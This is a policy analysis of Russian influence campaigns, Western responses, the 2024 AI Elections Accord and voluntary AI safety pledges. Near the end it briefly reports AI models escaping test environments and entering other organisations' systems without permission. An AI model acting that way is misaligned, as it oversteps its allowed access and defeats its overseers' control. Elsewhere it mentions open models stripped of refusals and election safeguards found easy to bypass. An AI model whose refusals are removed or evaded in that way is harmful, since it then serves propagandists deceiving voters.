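The files leaked in 2024 show how the agency described its work to the officials who paid for it. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, analysed more than 3,000 of them. The campaign's general aims were to weaken support for Ukraine and spread distrust in Western democracies, but some targets were explicitly electoral. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, by pdjukes, reports that one document defined success in Germany as 20% in the polls for the far-right AfD, and that another set the same figure for Marine Le Pen's National Rally in France.

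Vote shares are poor measures of an agency's work. The National Rally won about 31% in France's European election in June 2024, and the AfD won just under 21% in Germany's national election the following February. Both parties had benefited from years of anger over migration and living costs, so the agency could have reported success without persuading any voters.

Its activity quotas were no better. Court documents summarised in *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) include an instruction to post 50,000 comments a month across 20 regions of Ukraine, with a goal of 10 million engagements, which would have required an average of 200 per comment.

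In Foreign Affairs in September 2024, Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, described how the agency's reports in the leaked files presented news stories, company statements and official warnings about Doppelganger as proof of impact. He argued that anxious Western coverage helped the campaign more than anything the agency had posted. Pamment and Tsurtsumia agree that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's effect, and conclude that the agency used the countermeasures to strengthen its own position.

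A second leak, which Laine and colleagues reported in May 2026, contains the same kind of reporting about much cruder operations. In September 2025 someone left severed pig heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and Islamic centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court convicted three men over this and found that Russian intelligence structures had directed them. A leaked report on the operation ends with a long list of news articles that covered it. Other files describe green paint thrown on Paris synagogues and German cars vandalised in a way that would implicate the Green Party. Many of the leaked files have no clear author, so it is often uncertain whether the agency, the presidential administration or someone else planned a given action.

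The dates do not fit well with the idea that operators moved from online work to vandalism because platforms and sanctions had made that work difficult. A planning document from May 2023, two months before the EU sanctions, proposed "cognitive strikes" on the West and offered to supply people living abroad for street protests. The online work also continued alongside the vandalism.

### The costs of publicity and of silence

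If the agency profits from publicity, Western governments and researchers might do better to keep quiet. The second leak gives this argument some support. According to one message, taking part in influence campaigns around the world strengthens Russia's image as a global power. An operator who wants that image benefits from being accused, as Prigozhin evidently thought he did when he boasted about interfering in American elections.

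The agency was selling a service to a client that could not easily check the results, and it would have found other numbers to show if Western newspapers had ignored its work. According to the leaked files, one false story about Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, received 86 million views. Nothing in the files suggests that Russia's presidential administration would have cancelled the contract without the Western coverage.

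Keeping quiet about Doppelganger would also have harmed people. The outlets whose sites the agency copied needed to warn their readers, and Meta could not have explained its removals without describing the network. Sanctions and seizures require evidence that a government is willing to defend in public. Journalists would probably have found the cloned sites anyway and reported on them with less information.

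Some exposure clearly hurt the Social Design Agency. After the 2024 leak, Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the presidential administration who oversaw the agency's work, demanded to know why its head, Ilya Gambashidze, had kept notes of closed meetings. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* reproduces her questions, including whether Gambashidze worked for a foreign intelligence service. According to Laine and colleagues, by June 2025 staff were physically disconnecting the microphones and webcams in their laptops, and a colleague was reporting Gambashidze's movements to Zakharova. The loss of secrets caused this trouble, whereas the agency had treated articles about its fake news sites as good publicity.

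Rid does not recommend silence either. In another Foreign Affairs article, he and three co-authors argued that both playing down and exaggerating foreign propaganda help the propagandists. The sensible course is to publish evidence of who runs a campaign, along with an honest estimate of how few people it reached. That advice rests more on reasoning than on measurement. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, concedes that "we know remarkably little" about which interventions against such campaigns work.

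### The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik

The EU took a much blunter measure against the propaganda of RT and Sputnik, Russian state media outlets that broadcast under their own names. On 1 March 2022, five days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, EU governments adopted a regulation that suspended the broadcasting licences of several RT and Sputnik channels and forbade cable and satellite companies, internet providers and video platforms to carry their content. Unlike the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, the regulation applied to every operator in the EU, and national authorities could punish breaches. RT France challenged the ban, but the EU's General Court upheld it in July 2022.

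The main study of the ban's effect is *Censorship in Democracy* (2024), by Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues. It compared Twitter users in EU countries with users in countries outside the ban. EU users who had previously interacted with RT or Sputnik posted less pro-Russian material once the ban took effect. The difference disappeared within weeks, and other pro-Russian accounts appear to have filled the gap by posting more. The study measures only Twitter posts, so it cannot show how many television viewers RT lost.

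Material from Russian outlets could also reach audiences in other ways. *Partial Mobilization* (2023) compared Russian news sites with 732 Telegram channels and found that about two-thirds of the texts it collected had a counterpart in the other group. This shows that the two were closely connected, but not that the ban caused it.

There is direct evidence that RT itself moved into covert work. In September 2024, on the day it announced the Doppelganger seizures, the US Justice Department charged two RT employees with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. The indictment said that RT had lost its formal operations in the EU, Britain, Canada and the United States after the invasion of Ukraine, and quoted its editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, on the "entire empire of covert projects" that followed. Simonyan had reason to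 exaggerate, but her statement is consistent with the alleged payments. Later that month, Meta banned RT from its platforms worldwide, going further than the law required.

Doppelganger is a less certain case of displacement. Its cloned sites appeared within months of the ban, but EU DisinfoLab traces the wider operation to February 2022 or earlier, before the ban. The invasion gave Moscow a strong reason to expand covert propaganda whatever happened to RT, and the Internet Research Agency had used fake accounts for years while RT was still freely available. The ban did reduce what Russia could broadcast openly in Europe, and it pushed some of that work into less visible channels.

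### Storm-1516 and its planted stories

Storm-1516, a campaign named by Microsoft, spreads invented scandals, typically starting with a staged video in which an actor plays a witness or whistleblower. One series claimed that Zelensky and his wife had spent Western aid on yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), an early Clemson University study, compared the method with Soviet practice and found the modern version faster, cheaper and larger in volume.

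Operators launder a story by placing it on an obscure account or website, then paying better-known people to repeat it until real users share it without knowing its origin. One pro-Trump influencer told CNN that a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. The yacht story reached Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, who linked to it on X while arguing against aid to Ukraine.

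In May 2025 VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign manipulation online, published a report on 77 of these stories. According to *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), VIGINUM found that the campaign relied mainly on paid influencers with large followings and did not widely use bots or coordinated fake accounts. Platform rules against coordinated fake accounts therefore do not cover most of the campaign.

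Warren and colleagues also measured how far the stories changed what people talked about. They took 11 false stories about the Zelenskys' purchases, released between July 2023 and December 2024, and chose words that nobody had previously associated with the couple, such as "Cartier". They then compared X posts in the four weeks before each story with posts in the weeks after it. The words went from almost nothing to about 7.6% of all posts about the Zelenskys in the first week, and to about 1% in the next. A language model that sorted a sample of 40,000 posts found a broader change. Posts implying that Zelensky was corrupt rose by 6.8 percentage points in the week of a release, from a base of about 10%, then fell back. Averaged over the 78 weeks of the study, the increase was

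(11 × 6.8) / 78 ≈ 0.96 percentage points

or roughly a tenth more corruption talk than there would otherwise have been. That is a modest effect for 11 stories, but the campaign released about one story a week on all its subjects. Warren and colleagues suggest that it may have influenced 7 to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics if the other stories did as well, which is a large assumption. Talking about a scandal is also different from believing it, though they argue that politicians may respond to what their supporters seem to be discussing.

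Fact-checkers examined nearly every one of the 11 stories, often quickly. Posts debunking the corruption claims still made up less than 0.4% of the discussion, and posts supporting the claims outnumbered them by more than 27 to one.

Storm-1516 continued after the French report. Its operators built at least 175 websites for Moldova's election of September 2025, according to gnidaproject, and by July 2026 they were targeting Édouard Philippe, a French presidential candidate. Until late 2024 they relied on a standing network of fake news sites run by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia. At the end of that year the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow think tank that had helped to build the network with money from Russian military intelligence. Since 2025 the operators have mostly used a new website for each story and discarded it afterwards, except in large election campaigns. Seizing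 such a site achieves little once the story has spread. The sanctions, the exposure of Dougan's network or the end of the US presidential race may have prompted the change.

The second leak also connects the two campaigns. In the chats, Zakharova exchanged reports on Storm-1516's stories about Zelensky and Armenia's prime minister, and also dealt with the Social Design Agency's work. An official who can commission several contractors loses little when one of them attracts attention. The EU had sanctioned Zakharova in 2024, but she evidently kept her job.

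### The campaign before the 2026 midterms

By September 2026, US intelligence agencies had concluded that the Kremlin had authorised another online campaign before the congressional elections of 3 November. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which relays the New York Times's account, describes two waves of videos in one week, some imitating CNN or the BBC, that made false or unsupported claims about Democratic Senate candidates. The research company Graphika attributed the videos to another Russian operation, known as Matryoshka or Operation Overload. US officials considered the overall campaign less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones.

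Storm-1516 followed on 20 October with two fabricated videos accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces their spread. An account created the previous month posted them on X, and 15 apparent bots shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and smaller accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within a day. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

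View counts exaggerate what such campaigns achieve. Bloomberg found that posts by Russian bots could gain up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then none, with hardly any likes or reposts, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). This finding was about bots, so it may not fully apply to the influencers who spread the Talarico videos.

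Few assessments have appeared since the vote. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Open Measures' *After the Vote*, a review of social media around the election, found that rumours of fraud faded quickly once Trump said he was willing to accept the results. The Democrats' victory does not show that the campaign had no effect, because nobody knows how individual races would have gone without it. Darren Linvill of Clemson said in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, 6 December 2026) that Storm-1516 had been putting out new stories only the week before. The official assessment that Trump's 2018 order requires is due by 18 December, but it may stay classified.

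### The American cuts of 2025

The midterms were the first federal elections after the second Trump administration had dismantled much of the government's work on foreign influence. The administration closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In the same weeks, the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave and stopped funding a network that shared threat information with local election offices. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

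Bondi's memo closing the task force said the change would free resources for more urgent priorities and reduce the risk of officials abusing their powers, and Gabbard called the intelligence centre redundant. The administration's more prominent reason was censorship. Rubio accused the State Department office and its predecessor of using public money to silence Americans. This complaint had one concrete example behind it, since the predecessor had given a grant to a British organisation that also rated American news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation.

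Critics, including Democrats in Congress and former officials, reply that the units mainly tracked foreign governments, whose fake accounts aren't entitled to the protection given to Americans' speech. Closing a whole unit is a drastic response to an objectionable grant, which officials could have ended on its own. The censorship complaint is especially weak against the FBI's tip about Peace Data, which exposed a Russian operation that was deceiving American writers. Election officials also had practical complaints. Before the midterms, states and companies reported getting less federal help, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*.

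### Comparing 2024 with 2026

The cuts seem at first to test whether official attribution had restrained Russia. If it had, Russia should have done more once Washington stopped naming it. US officials instead described the 2026 campaign as smaller than some earlier ones, which might suggest that attribution had never restrained anyone.

The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. A foreign government has less to gain from influencing a midterm than a presidential election, so activity might have fallen anyway. The Trump administration was also less committed to Ukraine than its predecessor, which may have given Moscow less reason to interfere. The agencies that judged the campaign smaller had fewer people looking for it, and researchers had lost much of their access to X. Any of these factors could hide an increase caused by the cuts.

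Attribution also continued in 2026. Intelligence agencies still briefed Congress, and DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees found that their access had improved under Jay Clayton, the new intelligence chief. Private researchers publicly blamed Storm-1516 for the Talarico videos within days. Britain sanctioned 49 Social Design Agency employees in May 2026, including writers and translators. The cuts therefore removed one of several sources of public accusations.

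Events within the 2024 campaign are more informative, because the task force still existed and the candidates, the war and the platforms did not change from week to week. On 25 October 2024, federal agencies announced that Russians had made a video that appeared to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania, which had begun to circulate the day before. Within a week the same operation released another fake, in which a supposed Haitian immigrant claimed to have voted several times in Georgia. The agencies attributed that one within about a day too. Quick and accurate official attribution did not make the operators pause even for the days left before the election.

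The warnings may still have helped voters and local officials, who learned from an authoritative source that the videos were fake. This benefit is the most likely to have shrunk after the cuts, and the number of Russian videos doesn't measure it.

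## The 2024 AI Elections Accord

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected a flood of convincing AI fakes, although Storm-1516 usually stages its videos with actors. In January 2024, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Technology companies responded the next month with a joint pledge, the AI Elections Accord. No government signed it, so it could constrain a state only if the companies kept that state's operators from using their products.

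### Eight commitments for one year

Twenty companies signed the accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Six more had joined by May, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024), and the total later reached 27. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign.

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that either fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or give voters false information about when, where or how to vote. It exempts research models and tools meant mainly for businesses, and its definition leaves out written text. It therefore doesn't cover AI-written opinions posted by fake Americans,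 a method state operators use routinely.

The signatories made eight commitments "through 2024". They pledged to develop technology to identify AI-made content or certify a file's origin, assess their models for election risks, seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms, and seek to address what they found. They also pledged to share good practice with one another, tell the public what they were doing, keep consulting academics and civic groups, and support public education.

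The companies that signed the accord did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The accord set no benchmarks or reporting requirements. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, asked for monthly reports. It noted that half of the first signatories had made similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer but had reported too little for anyone to judge the results.

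### Who reported, and on what

The companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website invited progress statements for that September, and the Brennan Center asked all 27 for further information in December. The center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85% of companies replied to Warner, fewer than half sent a statement to the website, and 12 answered the December request. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok replied all three times. The average company addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

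The reviewers rated each reply on each commitment and kept a company's best result. The ratings for three signatories, from the Brennan Center (2025), show how much they varied:

| Commitment | Adobe | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Assess models | Not met | Met | Met |
| Detect content | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Address content | Partly met | Met | Met |
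| Share across the industry | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Tell the public | Partly met | Not met | Met |
| Consult outside experts | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Educate the public | Met | Not met | Not met |

All four "not met" ratings here mean that the company wrote nothing relevant. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted every company claim as true without checking it. Across the whole review, 65.5% of "not met" ratings were given because companies had not submitted reports. The ratings therefore measure how fully companies described their work, so a company that tested its models thoroughly but didn't report the tests would score worse than one that made them up.

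Outsiders could check some promises by reading a published policy or looking for a label on a video. They could not check how well a company had tested its models or how many fakes its detectors missed, and the accord gave no independent group the right to audit either. Some answers were also too vague to check. When asked about detection, X said its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe anything they did.

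### The companies' own account

Some entries in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* describe real work. In May 2024 Meta began labelling images made with other companies' generators, and TikTok began reading Content Credentials, metadata that records how a file was made. Anthropic tested its models for election misuse before votes in India, Mexico, South Africa and elsewhere. Microsoft reported training more than 4,700 people involved in politics in 23 countries. Other entries had little to do with the pledge. LG AI Research described a chatbot for employees of its parent group, the kind of business tool the accord exempts.

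Companies had started some of this work before they signed the accord. Meta had required political advertisers to disclose AI-made material since January 2024, and TikTok had offered creators a labelling tool since 2023. The clearest sign that the accord had an effect comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub tied its April 2024 rule against tools built for disinformation to its commitments as a signatory, then acted against projects that broke the rule.

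Labels mostly help with honest users. The Brennan Center warned in 2024 that anyone could strip the most widely adopted marking from an image in seconds, and covert operators have good reason to do so.

### What developers can see

Meta and OpenAI also listed their work against covert influence operations as progress under the accord. Such work is the most direct way a pledge like this could affect a government. A social media company sees only the finished posts, but an AI developer can see an operator's requests, drafts and sometimes internal paperwork. Investigators look at the language of the prompts, working hours and signs of concealed locations, then close the accounts and may warn other companies. The model can also refuse a request. OpenAI had begun publishing reports on these investigations by early 2024 and continued after the accord's term ended, so the accord probably was not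 the reason for them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run AI models, mainly Chinese. OpenAI could not confirm everything the user wrote, but it found online activity that matched some of the tactics.

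Other cases show that operators use these tools for much more than deepfakes:

- Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, translated articles and produced batches of comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that appeared to be in different parts of the world then posted them.
- In June 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of accounts probably based in China. One wrote comments and made images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that debate, although it also called the debate legitimate.
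- In October 2026 it banned Russian accounts behind a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, as Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported. OpenAI found possible links to a successor of Prigozhin's operations.
- On the same day it announced a ban on Iranian accounts that had used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers.

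The Russian operation was the first OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category 5 on its impact scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet in most of the activity OpenAI saw, the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, not to make propaganda. ChatGPT did help them forge "leaked" documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

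Other developers have made similar disclosures. By early 2024 Microsoft, like OpenAI, had reported that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using its AI systems to support hacking. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that Anthropic has described Russian and Iranian attempts to build fake profiles and news sites with its model Claude. In September 2026, too late to help voters, Anthropic announced that it had disabled accounts that supplied Russian state media and amplified invented claims about Maia Sandu before Moldova's 2025 election.

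### Moving to other models

An operator whose account is banned can open another or use a different model. Some operators keep returning to the American services. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the Russian operators in Latin America reached it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, 15 months before the announcement.

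Other operators use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) examined Storm-1516, which it calls CopyCop. The network had set up more than 300 websites that year and begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Researchers found evidence that it wrote articles with two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that had been altered to remove the built-in refusals. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the equipment.

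Meta signed the accord, but it cannot see how people use a copy of Llama on a server in Moscow or cut off their access. The Brennan Center raised this objection in 2024, writing that companies releasing open models could not know how much hostile operators were using them.

The change fits the displacement grade, though its cause is uncertain. Storm-1516 could have moved towards a private model because it feared bans, but it could also have wanted lower costs or fewer refusals. The Chinese case is stronger, because OpenAI's model refused a specific request and the campaign apparently proceeded anyway. No developer's rule persuaded a government to drop its aim in either case. The bans did give outsiders an unusual view of how the operators work, and OpenAI's findings can help other companies, as they did with the Burke Institute.

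### Why AI fakes mattered less than feared in 2024

The Brennan Center concluded that there was no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) notes that US intelligence found generative AI in both Russian and Iranian efforts to influence the American vote. Explanations differ as to why it had so little effect.

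Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, partly credits AI laboratories and public policy for the limited disruption. The laboratories' most important decision may have been to hold back products. In May 2024 OpenAI was restricting Sora, its video generator, to selected testers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not expect a release before the US election. Google also limited access to its generator, Veo. The accord did not require either company to wait, and both had other reasons for caution, including the quality of the products and the risk of a scandal.

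Ordinary platform enforcement also played a part. Meta removes posts that break its rules whether a person or a machine made them, so its existing work against fake accounts covered much AI-made material. The law may have helped too, since US regulators had confirmed that AI voices in robocalls were illegal. Many states passed laws on election deepfakes, but most were new, and the R Street Institute considers their deterrent effect nearly impossible to measure. The institute emphasises the public's scepticism about online content.

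The best-supported explanation is that operators had limited use for better fakes. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI compared posts that one operation had generated in the same batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the main difference was probably the popularity of the accounts that posted them. If operators mainly lack an audience, cheaper content adds little. Storm-1516 could already get attention with an actor, a camera and paid influencers. However, this evidence comes from a few operations that OpenAI caught, and audiences may react differently to better video. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability.

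### After the accord lapsed

The commitments expired at the end of 2024. In February 2025 the Munich Security Conference helped bring together 25 people from companies, governments, universities and civic groups to discuss the accord's future, but its account of the meeting mentions no new pledge. Only the companies' own policies remained. OpenAI and Anthropic still forbid users to deceive people about elections and still publish reports on the operations they find, but they choose when to publish and how much detail to include.

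In an outside test before the midterms, reported in *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) found the election safeguards of six popular models easy to bypass. Federal agencies had also cut back their help, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that AI was meanwhile making deceptive messages cheaper to produce.

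Chatbots can now spread false stories as well as write them. Drozdiak describes a study by CASM Technology, a research company, in which chatbots cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in response to nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. In the midterm campaign, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The accord would not have covered a chatbot's written answer, and an operator can plant a story for chatbots to find without an account that a developer could close.

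## Voluntary AI safety commitments compared with this record

Under the AI Elections Accord, companies tried to limit what other people did with their products. Most voluntary AI safety commitments concern the companies' own conduct, such as how they test their strongest models and what they do if a test goes badly. A company that keeps such a pledge changes the conduct the pledge covers, but a platform that removed Russian accounts did not change what the Russian government wanted. Governments have also made promises about AI, but these require much less of the governments themselves.

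### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to a list of commitments with the Biden administration. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they promised to have their systems tested for security before release, partly by independent experts. The number of signatories later grew to 16. A fuller text from September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, adds two limits. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the best the company has already produced, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

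The next pledge went further. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each policy would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

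The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour in training and in use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
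- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar cases.

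The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet every December deadline without a completed audit or any new technical controls in place.

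### How far they kept earlier promises

Reviews of the earlier pledges have found partial compliance, with large differences between companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used public disclosures to score the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

The companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Low scores may partly reflect a sensible reluctance to describe defences to thieves, but a company with poor defences would have the same reason to keep quiet, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

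The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required a public document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the 16 original signatories when the policies were due and found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies, equivalent to 60% of the signatories. Meta and xAI appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents, so a company can publish a policy that lacks some of what it promised to include.

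The AI Safety Index of July 2026 covers safety practice more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, which compiles it, campaigns for much tighter control of AI, so its choice of standards is not neutral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe) failed.

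The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems crossed specified danger thresholds. This finding is more worrying than the grades. Publishing a policy takes some staff time, while a pause could lose a company its place in the market, so the pause was the commitment most likely to make a company act against its interests. All four companies retreated from it before it was tested.

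### Pledges that became law

Some of these promises now have legal force under US state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks and must publish their reasons for any substantial change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar publication rule, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

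These laws follow the path of the EU's disinformation code, which began as a voluntary text and became a legal benchmark. The Seoul pledge had led more companies to write frameworks, so legislators could require something many companies were already doing. But the companies still write the frameworks, and neither state sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

### What governments promised

International texts on AI mostly set out how companies should behave, or commit governments to further talks. The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries launched in 2023, produced principles and a code of conduct that call on "organizations" developing advanced AI to test their systems throughout development, including with independent outsiders. A government can endorse all of this without changing its own AI programmes.

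| Text | Governments that accepted it | What it commits them to do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China | Cooperate on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI |
| Hiroshima Process, 2023 | The G7 | Promote a code addressed to developers |
| US–China statement in Lima, November 2024 | The United States and China | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control |
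| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | Support open, inclusive and safe AI |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States | Support security, industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation |
| Trump–Xi understanding in Shenzhen, November 2026 | The United States and China | Keep humans involved in major military decisions |

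The United States refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi a year later more because the text had changed than because its position had. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) describes the newer declaration as part of a shift towards voluntary measures and faster innovation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, spoke at the same summit of rejecting global governance of AI. Later in 2026 all the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that favours light regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies. Non-binding agreements can therefore spread an expectation that governments should not restrict AI.

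The nuclear statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima is the clearest promise by governments about their own conduct. It required nothing new of the United States, which had already declared in 2022 that a human would remain involved in any decision to launch. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking had similarly required nothing new of Washington. There is no public sign that either country had planned to let a machine make the launch decision. Nobody can point to conduct that the statement changed, though it may still be useful if it makes such a plan harder to propose later.

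Trump and Xi extended the subject to military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first described an agreement to involve humans in "any military decisions" and then one about major military operations. These promises are very different because an air-defence system may have to make many minor decisions faster than a person can. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

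The United States and China also agreed in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, and in September to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, calls the Chinese summary of the summit light on details. Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A channel lets one government warn another quickly, but it does not make either hold back. The White House's warning to Moscow over such a channel in 2016 did not end the Russian operation.

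### Rewards and the fear of losing control

Rulers invited election observers largely because aid, trade and membership of international organisations depended on looking democratic. AI companies have no comparable reward for passing an audit. The White House accord offers them freedom from regulation, which they already have. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, and a believable threat to do so would give the companies a reason to comply. But Trump has generally resisted new AI rules, so the threat is weak at federal level.

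The most obvious reward for governments is access to computer chips. The most advanced AI chips come from very few firms, and in November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was the best China could buy under American licences. Washington could offer better chips in return for safety measures. But Bessent said Chinese orders for the H200 had been scarce because China was trying to build its own supply. A country with its own chips would care less about American licences, just as rulers who could get help from Moscow cared less about Western election observers.

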